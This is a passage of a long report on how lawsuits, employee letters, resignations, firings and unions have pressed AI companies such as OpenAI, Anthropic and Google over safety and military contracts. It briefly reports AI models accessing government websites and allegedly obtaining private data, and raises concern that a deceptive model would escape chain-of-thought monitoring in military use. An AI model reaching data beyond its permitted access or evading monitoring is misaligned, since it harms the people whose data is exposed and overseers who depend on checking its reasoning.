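Harm is harder to prove when most of it lies in the future. The nonprofits can cite real intrusions, but these fall far short of human extinction, and some were minor. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had visited US agency websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, but said they saw only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). California has a stronger example from June, when OpenAI's models allegedly obtained private data from Australian government websites.

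Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Bonta opened a formal investigation about two months after the Hugging Face attack, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued in mid-November. That is quick for a state government, but OpenAI released its next flagship model in the same four months. The models in evidence will probably be obsolete by the time a trial ends.

The companies could also ask the federal government for protection, because federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace the states' separate ones. An executive order cannot preempt state consumer law by itself, so preemption depends on Congress, and the Democrats who won control of it in November want more regulation. A company can also challenge a state's law directly,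 as xAI did in April 2026 when it contested Colorado's AI statute on constitutional grounds.

Officials have aims of their own, which campaigners can't control. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has made opposition to large technology companies part of his politics, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, but he sits on a White House task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it. California is suing OpenAI, but AI investment, half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Public opinion gives officials a reason to restrain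 the industry, since 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

### Who started what

Of these actions, campaign groups started only The Midas Project's accusation, Public Citizen's letters and the nonprofits' suit. Families brought the private cases about suicides and shootings. The officials seem to have acted mostly on their own initiative. Florida began with the chat logs of an accused murderer, and the August letter and California's suit followed an attack that OpenAI itself had announced. The FTC opened its investigation over the summer and has not explained why.

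Critics have influenced the official cases less directly, with insiders providing credible statements for officials to quote. Florida's motion uses Coxon's resignation post, and California's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "irreversible loss of control".

The nonprofits can drop their suit in exchange for a concession, which a campaign cannot do with the larger state cases. But officials can sometimes get concessions without suing. In February 2026 Canadian authorities demanded changes after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the account of an alleged school shooter in 2025 and not told the police. OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement, but British Columbia later sued the company over the shooting, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

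## Safety letters from employees

Some of the best quotations officials have used against AI companies came from employees. They can also hurt a company directly by leaving, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the three holdout directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director, apologised and signed the letter. Altman was reinstated within five days. Two of the three holdouts left the board, and Bret Taylor became its chair. The staff had proposed him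 in their letter, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

The OpenAI employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was unusually credible. Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI staff, so those who signed did not risk unemployment. The South China Morning Post reported in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* that OpenAI's investors were also trying to bring Altman back. Many employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares at a reported valuation of $86 billion was unlikely to go ahead after a mass departure. The board could have left OpenAI with 23 employees by refusing the demands, and accepting them would not have reduced the company's revenue.

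Employees can use this power for any purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed partly to overrule the company's management, and when it tried to do so by firing Sam Altman, the employees stopped it. The directors had not said that safety was the reason, and the employees may have been right about Altman. But the largest staff revolt in the AI industry so far weakened a board that was meant to restrain the company, which is a reason for caution among campaigners who hope that employees will restrain AI companies.

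### What limits the lever

AI companies compete for the few people who can train a leading model. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's CEO, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious reason to believe this, since it supports his case that Anthropic improves the industry by competing in it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, likes the idea but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

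Employees also know things that outsiders can't find out, such as whether a safety test was rushed. Confidentiality agreements restrict what they can do with that knowledge.

Much of a researcher's pay is equity that vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. People who leave early lose the unvested part, and those who stay have a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly. Foreign researchers in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally have 60 days after a job ends to find another employer or leave the country. A rival can solve the visa problem by hiring them, but then the protest helps the rival. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI safety team that was promised a fifth of the company's computing power, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. He joined Anthropic later that month, so OpenAI lost an important researcher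 but the industry had as many people building advanced AI as before.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Also in May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to give up shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

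Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing this should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

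This is one of the clearest victories AI company employees have won on safety, and the bargaining rule helps explain why. OpenAI gave up a clause it said it had never used, and keeping it would have frightened recruits who read the news. Because reporters had the documents, the company could not dispute the facts for long. In July 2024, whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators.

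### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI backed down, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. All four signatories still at OpenAI were anonymous, which supported the letter's claim that staff reasonably feared retaliation.

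The signatories argued that AI companies know much more about the risks of their systems than they have to disclose, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, so they may not cover warnings about a dangerous model that is legal to build. The letter set out four principles, which have fared differently since.

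| What the signatories wanted | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that bar criticism about risk, and no threats to vested pay | OpenAI had already released most former staff; Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 ruled out agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but not one to an independent body |
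| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or independent experts, while protecting trade secrets | OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies; SB 53 protects some reports inside the company and to officials, but none to the press |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No leading developer appears to have agreed |

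OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", while Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). None of the three companies accepted the four principles in its first response.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the biggest advance on the list, but it is narrow. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its conduct poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. These provisions do not protect engineers outside the safety teams, or safety researchers who take their concerns to a nonprofit instead of an official.

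### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, on 28 July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a much larger letter addressed to the US government. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that the world might need more time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

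The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz thought this was skilful drafting. The letter avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown" and did not spell out the worst risks, so people could sign it while disagreeing about how soon, or even whether, a slowdown would be needed.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 867 of them named, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Willison found 1,324 a few days later, and by the autumn there were nearly 1,400. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, one of the signatories, guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading developers. That is far below the 97% who signed for Altman in 2023, but it is a large share for a statement about the dangers of the signatories' own work.

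The senior signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the letter, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

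Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the employees' letter. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes Anthropic as "glad to see broad agreement" on the need for tools to pace development. OpenAI agreed that pacing might become necessary and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied. The next day, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

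*Pacing the Frontier* put little pressure on employers, if any. The signatories made no threats and set no deadline, and the person who could grant their request was in the White House. One company's chief executive signed the petition and another company helped write it, so it looks more like an industry lobbying for rules, with its staff lending credibility. The argument that it is too risky for any company to slow down alone also gives each one a reason to continue until the government acts.

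Still, the letter may have made later pressure easier. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because he thought it would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves. An employee who asks for a slowdown after the letter can quote the employer's own statement and point to respected people who have taken a similar position.

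### What the companies did by December 2026

Six weeks after the letter, Amodei (2026) went further than its signatories in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. His first reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Anthropic also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same on 12 September.

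Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's second essay. OpenAI announced its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will examine OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but reached the same conclusion. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

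The companies have also taken some steps related to the pace of AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI published data on how well successive models predict text and suggested using it to measure progress. Anthropic has postponed training its next model, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either the old start date or the new one. Mynavi News (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from model development to safety and similar work and is moving more than 100 others. Changing their daily work could matter more to staff than a postponement.

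The US government, which the signatories had addressed, has done less. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but gives neither country a way to control the pace of development.

### Resigning and being fired

Jacob Coxon, whose post Florida's attorney general quoted in court, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, and his resignation drew lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Coxon reached an audience that few of the signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* could have reached alone. Reporters and politicians can reasonably take someone more seriously for giving up a job to speak out. He has also pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so it would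 be hard to accuse him of profiting from the company he criticises.

A few weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had spoken publicly about AI risk or OpenAI. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, and denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. Balesni wrote that in his exit call the company said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while OpenAI claimed a further breach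 of trust that it did not describe. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the evidence, but the case shows how much the gaps in the law matter. *A Right to Warn* would have let employees raise concerns about risk with a suitable independent organisation if they protected trade secrets. SB 53 does not cover such conversations, so an employer can treat them as a breach of confidentiality.

In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and to let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors. The researchers had also worried that OpenAI would retreat from its promise on evaluators, and NPR and Mowshowitz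 interpreted the pilot as such a retreat.

### Whether safety staff do better to stay

People who stay can influence decisions before anyone outside hears about them, and if they quit, their replacements might care less. The work of the three OpenAI researchers is good evidence for this view. According to one post that Mowshowitz quotes, they had central roles in *Pacing the Frontier*, in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in an effort to agree on a standard across companies for monitoring models. They could not easily have done the last two from outside the company.

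The employees' influence within OpenAI lasted only as long as the company chose to employ them. Staying also has a less visible drawback, because a company can point to its safety researchers as proof that it takes the risks seriously, even if it overrules them whenever a release is at stake.

Employees who are willing to leave appear to have had more success so far in winning specific concessions. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated by threatening to resign, and the company changed its exit terms after departing employees such as Kokotajlo had refused to sign them. Neither concession changed how OpenAI trains its models. This evidence is also skewed, because resignations are public, while outsiders rarely learn when a researcher persuades a manager to delay a release.

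A resignation also works only once, and is strongest when the person has recent knowledge of something specific. A general warning can be repeated, but an employer can easily agree with it. Safety staff could combine the two by copying the 2023 method and pledging to leave if their company crossed a stated line, with the pledge taking effect only when enough colleagues had signed. They don't appear to have tried this. They would probably get far fewer signatures than *Pacing the Frontier* did, and they would need somewhere to work other than a competing AI developer.

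## Campaigns against military and surveillance work

Employees have also tried to stop AI companies from selling to armies and security agencies. Their best-known victory was at Google in 2018, but the company has since reversed most of its concessions.

### Project Maven

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, partly to help find targets. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company drop the work, according to Truthout's *Google Employees Resign Over Artificial Intelligence Contract With Department of Defense*. About a dozen resigned. Tech workers outside Google started a petition aimed at IBM, Microsoft and Amazon as well as Google, Fortune (2018) reported.

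In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons made mainly to injure people, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. That autumn it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

Google gave up little money on Maven itself. Executives told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, although internal emails showed that they hoped for much more later. The signatories made up roughly 5% of the workforce, and Google needed to keep and recruit people like them. Under the bargaining rule, Google appeared to have less to lose by conceding than by refusing.

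The campaign changed Google's conduct, but Maven continued because the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Palantir's version of the system now helps military staff identify potential targets faster, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

### How Google took back its promise

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to co-founder Demis Hassabis. In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

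On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing that Google had rewritten its AI principles and dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. He later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, then a DeepMind safety researcher, calls that statement impossible to reconcile with the edit. Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that people make principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them when the benefits look large. This is a good objection to replacing a ban with a judgement, though the old ban was blunt, and Turner himself wanted to allow defensive uses such as missile defence.

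Google had meanwhile made it harder for staff to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). She thought Google had learned to do this from Maven. Companies also close old software for other reasons, but closing these channels makes organising harder whatever the motive.

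Google also became willing to fire employees over protests. In April 2024, employees opposed to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, saying they had disrupted their colleagues' work. Organisers said some of those fired had only been bystanders. Google maintained that Nimbus was not meant for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, and it kept the contract.

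In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to give up military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. They wanted a review of how military clients used DeepMind's technology and a new body to govern such uses. In August, TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google had taken no decisive action. About the same share of the workforce had signed the Maven letter, so the level of staff support alone doesn't explain why that letter worked and this one did not.

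### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's employees achieved more with their campaign. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former staff, began pressing the company in 2024 to end its contracts with the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.) Microsoft fired two organisers that October after a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters, and in April 2025 it dismissed two engineers who interrupted its 50th anniversary celebrations. In May it said reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

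On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters and then occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four more employees.

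On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspapers' account and that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft made a rare concession by withdrawing a service that a military customer was already using, but the campaign had asked for much more. Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data off Microsoft's servers soon after the August article, apparently intending to use Amazon's instead, so the surveillance may have continued with little interruption.

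The employees deserve only part of the credit. Microsoft resisted more than a year of protests and gave way seven weeks after the article. But the reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, and the occupations kept the story in the news while the lawyers worked. Microsoft also had a simple rule to enforce, since its standard terms already banned the practice.

Google and Amazon may not have the same option in Israel. In October 2025 the same three publications reported that the Nimbus contract bars the two companies from restricting the government's use of their services, even when that use breaks their ordinary terms. If that is right, campaigners against Nimbus are asking Google to break a contract, which is much harder than enforcing its usual terms.

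### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand

In early 2026 the US government began pressing AI companies to drop their own limits on military use. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), a Pentagon memo of 9 January gave its AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" terms. These terms let the military use a model for any legal purpose, without limits set by the vendor.

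Anthropic had a Pentagon contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday the 27th to remove those limits. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which would drive away military contractors, or to use emergency powers to force it to supply its models. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do for surveillance.

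Employees at its competitors Google and OpenAI tried to keep their own companies from taking its place. In an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, they asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and refuse the same demands. They warned that the government's strategy depended on each company fearing that the others would give in. More than 300 people at Google and over 60 at OpenAI had signed by the deadline, and the total approached 900 within days.

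The government labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the government. Hegseth first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even for unrelated work, but later retreated from that claim. Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in May.

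Anthropic's refusal was costly, because businesses could not be sure whether the government would punish them for using Claude. But it did not ruin the company, which went public in November at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Other developers that cite the danger of retaliation have a fair point about 2026, but their argument is weaker now.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI said its contract protected the same red lines as Anthropic's. The published wording allowed "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits on surveillance and weapons largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, both of which the government can change. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and many users joined the QuitGPT boycott. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and within days OpenAI negotiated new wording, under which the model "shall not be intentionally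 used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers personal data that agencies buy commercially. Altman also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

In April, Google staff wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). About 600 people signed, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. They argued that only a complete refusal could guarantee that Google would not be linked to inhumane uses (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). Almost immediately, news broke that Google had signed a deal. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon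 AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by then. That is around half a percent of the workforce, a tenth of the share that signed the Maven letter. Many staff had not heard of the contract because Google had not announced it internally, so the closed forums may have helped keep the number of signatures low.

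| | OpenAI, first version | OpenAI, revised | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained" monitoring of private information, as existing law defines the limits | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | The model "should not be used for" it without appropriate human oversight and control |
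| Autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them on its own where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged | Same "should not" wording as for surveillance |
| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | OpenAI controls them | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

Legal experts told Nolan that Google's wording, which uses "should not" rather than "shall not", puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the government could do anything lawful under Google's terms, while OpenAI's contract seemed to contain at least some guarantee about surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undercut the guarantee.

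Only the companies and the government can enforce these contracts. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. Google has reportedly accepted that it has no right to veto lawful military decisions. Employees and the public cannot read most of either contract.

A company can enforce a binding term only if it learns of violations, and Google's models can run on military systems that have no connection to Google. Turner adds a safety concern. Google's plans for catching a deceptive model rely partly on trained people reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Turner doubts that the military has such people. If it doesn't, a misaligned model would face the least scrutiny in one of the most dangerous places to deploy it.

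### The argument for the contracts

The Pentagon mainly argues that AI companies should not decide how the military uses their products. Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Under this argument, a commander cannot have a supplier's lawyers interpreting a usage policy during an attack. Such decisions should rest with a government that voters can remove and a Congress that can change the law, rather than with an AI company's unelected chief executive.

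Defence officials also think delay is dangerous. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology research, has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Military.com that it would be irresponsible not to push AI as far as possible when adversaries are doing so (Dennis, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*). He accepts that intelligence failures are a real risk and says a human still makes the final decision to fire. Chell has a financial interest in the military agreeing with him because he sells it drones.

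Google says it is proud to support national security alongside other leading companies and shares the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reviews government contracts under its AI principles. Its managers can also point out that nearly every competitor has accepted similar terms, and Hassabis argues that companies must work with governments for democratic values to prevail. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and presented its deal partly as a way to calm the dispute.

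The argument about democratic authority is strong against a company that wants to control a military operation but much weaker against one that declines to sell, as any supplier may, and Anthropic had refused a change to a contract the government had already signed. The claim that mass surveillance is illegal is also less reassuring than it sounds. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers and feed it to AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

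Human oversight has similar limits. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, a person can hardly review them meaningfully. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, has questioned whether the rush is displacing rigorous testing. His criticism is more awkward for the Pentagon than that of the Google engineers who protested against Maven, because he built the programme.

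### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner's account of early 2026 is the most detailed public record of an employee campaign at an AI company. The campaign began in January, after federal officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the Department of Homeland Security.

Turner decided against the usual methods because Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he thought it would do the same if a hundred engineers quit. He believed AI teams depend on a few stars, so a credible threat of losing one might be enough. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had publicly criticised the shootings and had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Turner also thought a larger group of senior people would be vulnerable because Google could offer some of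 them huge bonuses, and once a few accepted, the rest would lose confidence.

In February, the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic led him to focus instead on stopping a similar deal at Google. He posted about it in a DeepMind discussion channel, where more than 125 people reacted with hearts. He then approached those people privately, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels. With friends' help, he collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition urging Dean to act.

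On 9 March, at Turner's prompting, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's suit. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures and memories of Maven made some officials wary of relying on the company, since it might back out again. This wariness was probably the campaign's largest effect. The 2018 protest was still hurting Google's standing with the military eight years later, though that also gave Google a reason to show that it had changed.

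Turner wanted Dean to have something specific to demand, so he used his holidays to write a 25-page set of contract terms and oversight rules. The proposal would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of civilians. A seven-member body appointed by the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud division. Management could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed this. Military and surveillance lawyers gave Turner advice and some praise.

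Turner brought the proposal to lunch with Dean on 17 March, but Dean did not take up the idea of heading the new body. Turner then sent it directly to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him on to their juniors, who liked the proposal but said a response would take months. Turner asked the two senior staff for a decision and heard nothing. In late April he learned from a group chat that Google had signed. He left in June without joining another developer.

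Turner's explanation is that powerful people who had promised to oppose autonomous weapons would not act when it required a sacrifice. He is especially critical of the AI scientist Stuart Russell, who agreed on stage at a Paris conference to seek a statement from his ethics association. The association told members that it would poll them but never did. Turner also infers that Dean did not threaten to resign, because he thinks the contract would have contained binding limits if Dean had.

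That inference is shaky, and Turner offers it as a guess. Google might have judged a dispute with the Trump administration to be worse than losing Dean, particularly while it was fighting antitrust cases in court. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so the most he could have achieved was for Google to refuse the contract while its rivals signed. Dean left in August anyway. No public evidence connects his departure to the contract, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) places it amid wider trouble at DeepMind, where Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job to become chairman.

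Turner's method had its own weaknesses. It depended entirely on a man who had never agreed to resign. Senior managers kept saying that Google would not sign, which gave sympathetic colleagues a reason to wait. Turner also refused to talk to reporters, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from the inside and be fair to people like Dean. That was honourable, but press coverage is the tactic with the best evidence behind it, and the contract was already in force by the time he used it.

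Google's ethics process still stops some work. Turner notes that the company withdrew from bidding for a military drone contract while it was moving towards the classified deal. Reviewers can identify a project that is obviously for a weapon, but they have little to examine when the customer may use a general-purpose model for anything lawful.

### Resignations and a union

More people left in the autumn. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had publicly criticised the contract, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses and little ability to see them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on electricity grids, resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to the Israeli and American contracts. She said her concern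 was what companies were doing now, whereas colleagues elsewhere had quit over fears of AI turning on humanity.

Liguori had spent more than a year organising before she quit. She helped run a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026, and the day after the Pentagon deal emerged, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes an interview in which she said she now thinks staff should have gone on strike.

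Her departure may have won a concession she had not sought. She published her employment contract, which bars staff for life from disparaging DeepMind, and the company is now considering amending the clause for existing contracts, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). OpenAI backed down over a similar clause in 2024, and for Google too this would be a much smaller concession than giving up a customer.

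The remaining organisers began a union drive in February 2025, after Google removed the weapons pledge. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them, after 98% of voting CWU members at DeepMind backed the move. Google replied that there had been no vote among staff in general, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month the company declined voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

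The talks did not produce an agreement. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report in WIRED, says around 1,000 staff would be covered and the organisers intend to demand an end to the military contracts. A CWU official accused management of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google says it has negotiated in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

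If the unions win the ballot, Google will have to bargain with them, but perhaps not over military work. Management argues that compulsory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays. That is the default scope under British law, and widening it requires the employer's agreement. The organisers also want individuals to have the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that helps to automate killing. This right is easier to present as a condition of employment than a demand to cancel a contract. That also matters for strikes, because British law protects strikers only in disputes about matters such as their terms and duties at work. Even a union with narrow bargaining rights could make a stoppage easier to organise, and DeepMind would find it hard to replace the people who maintain Gemini.

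## Consumer boycotts, app stores and user backlash

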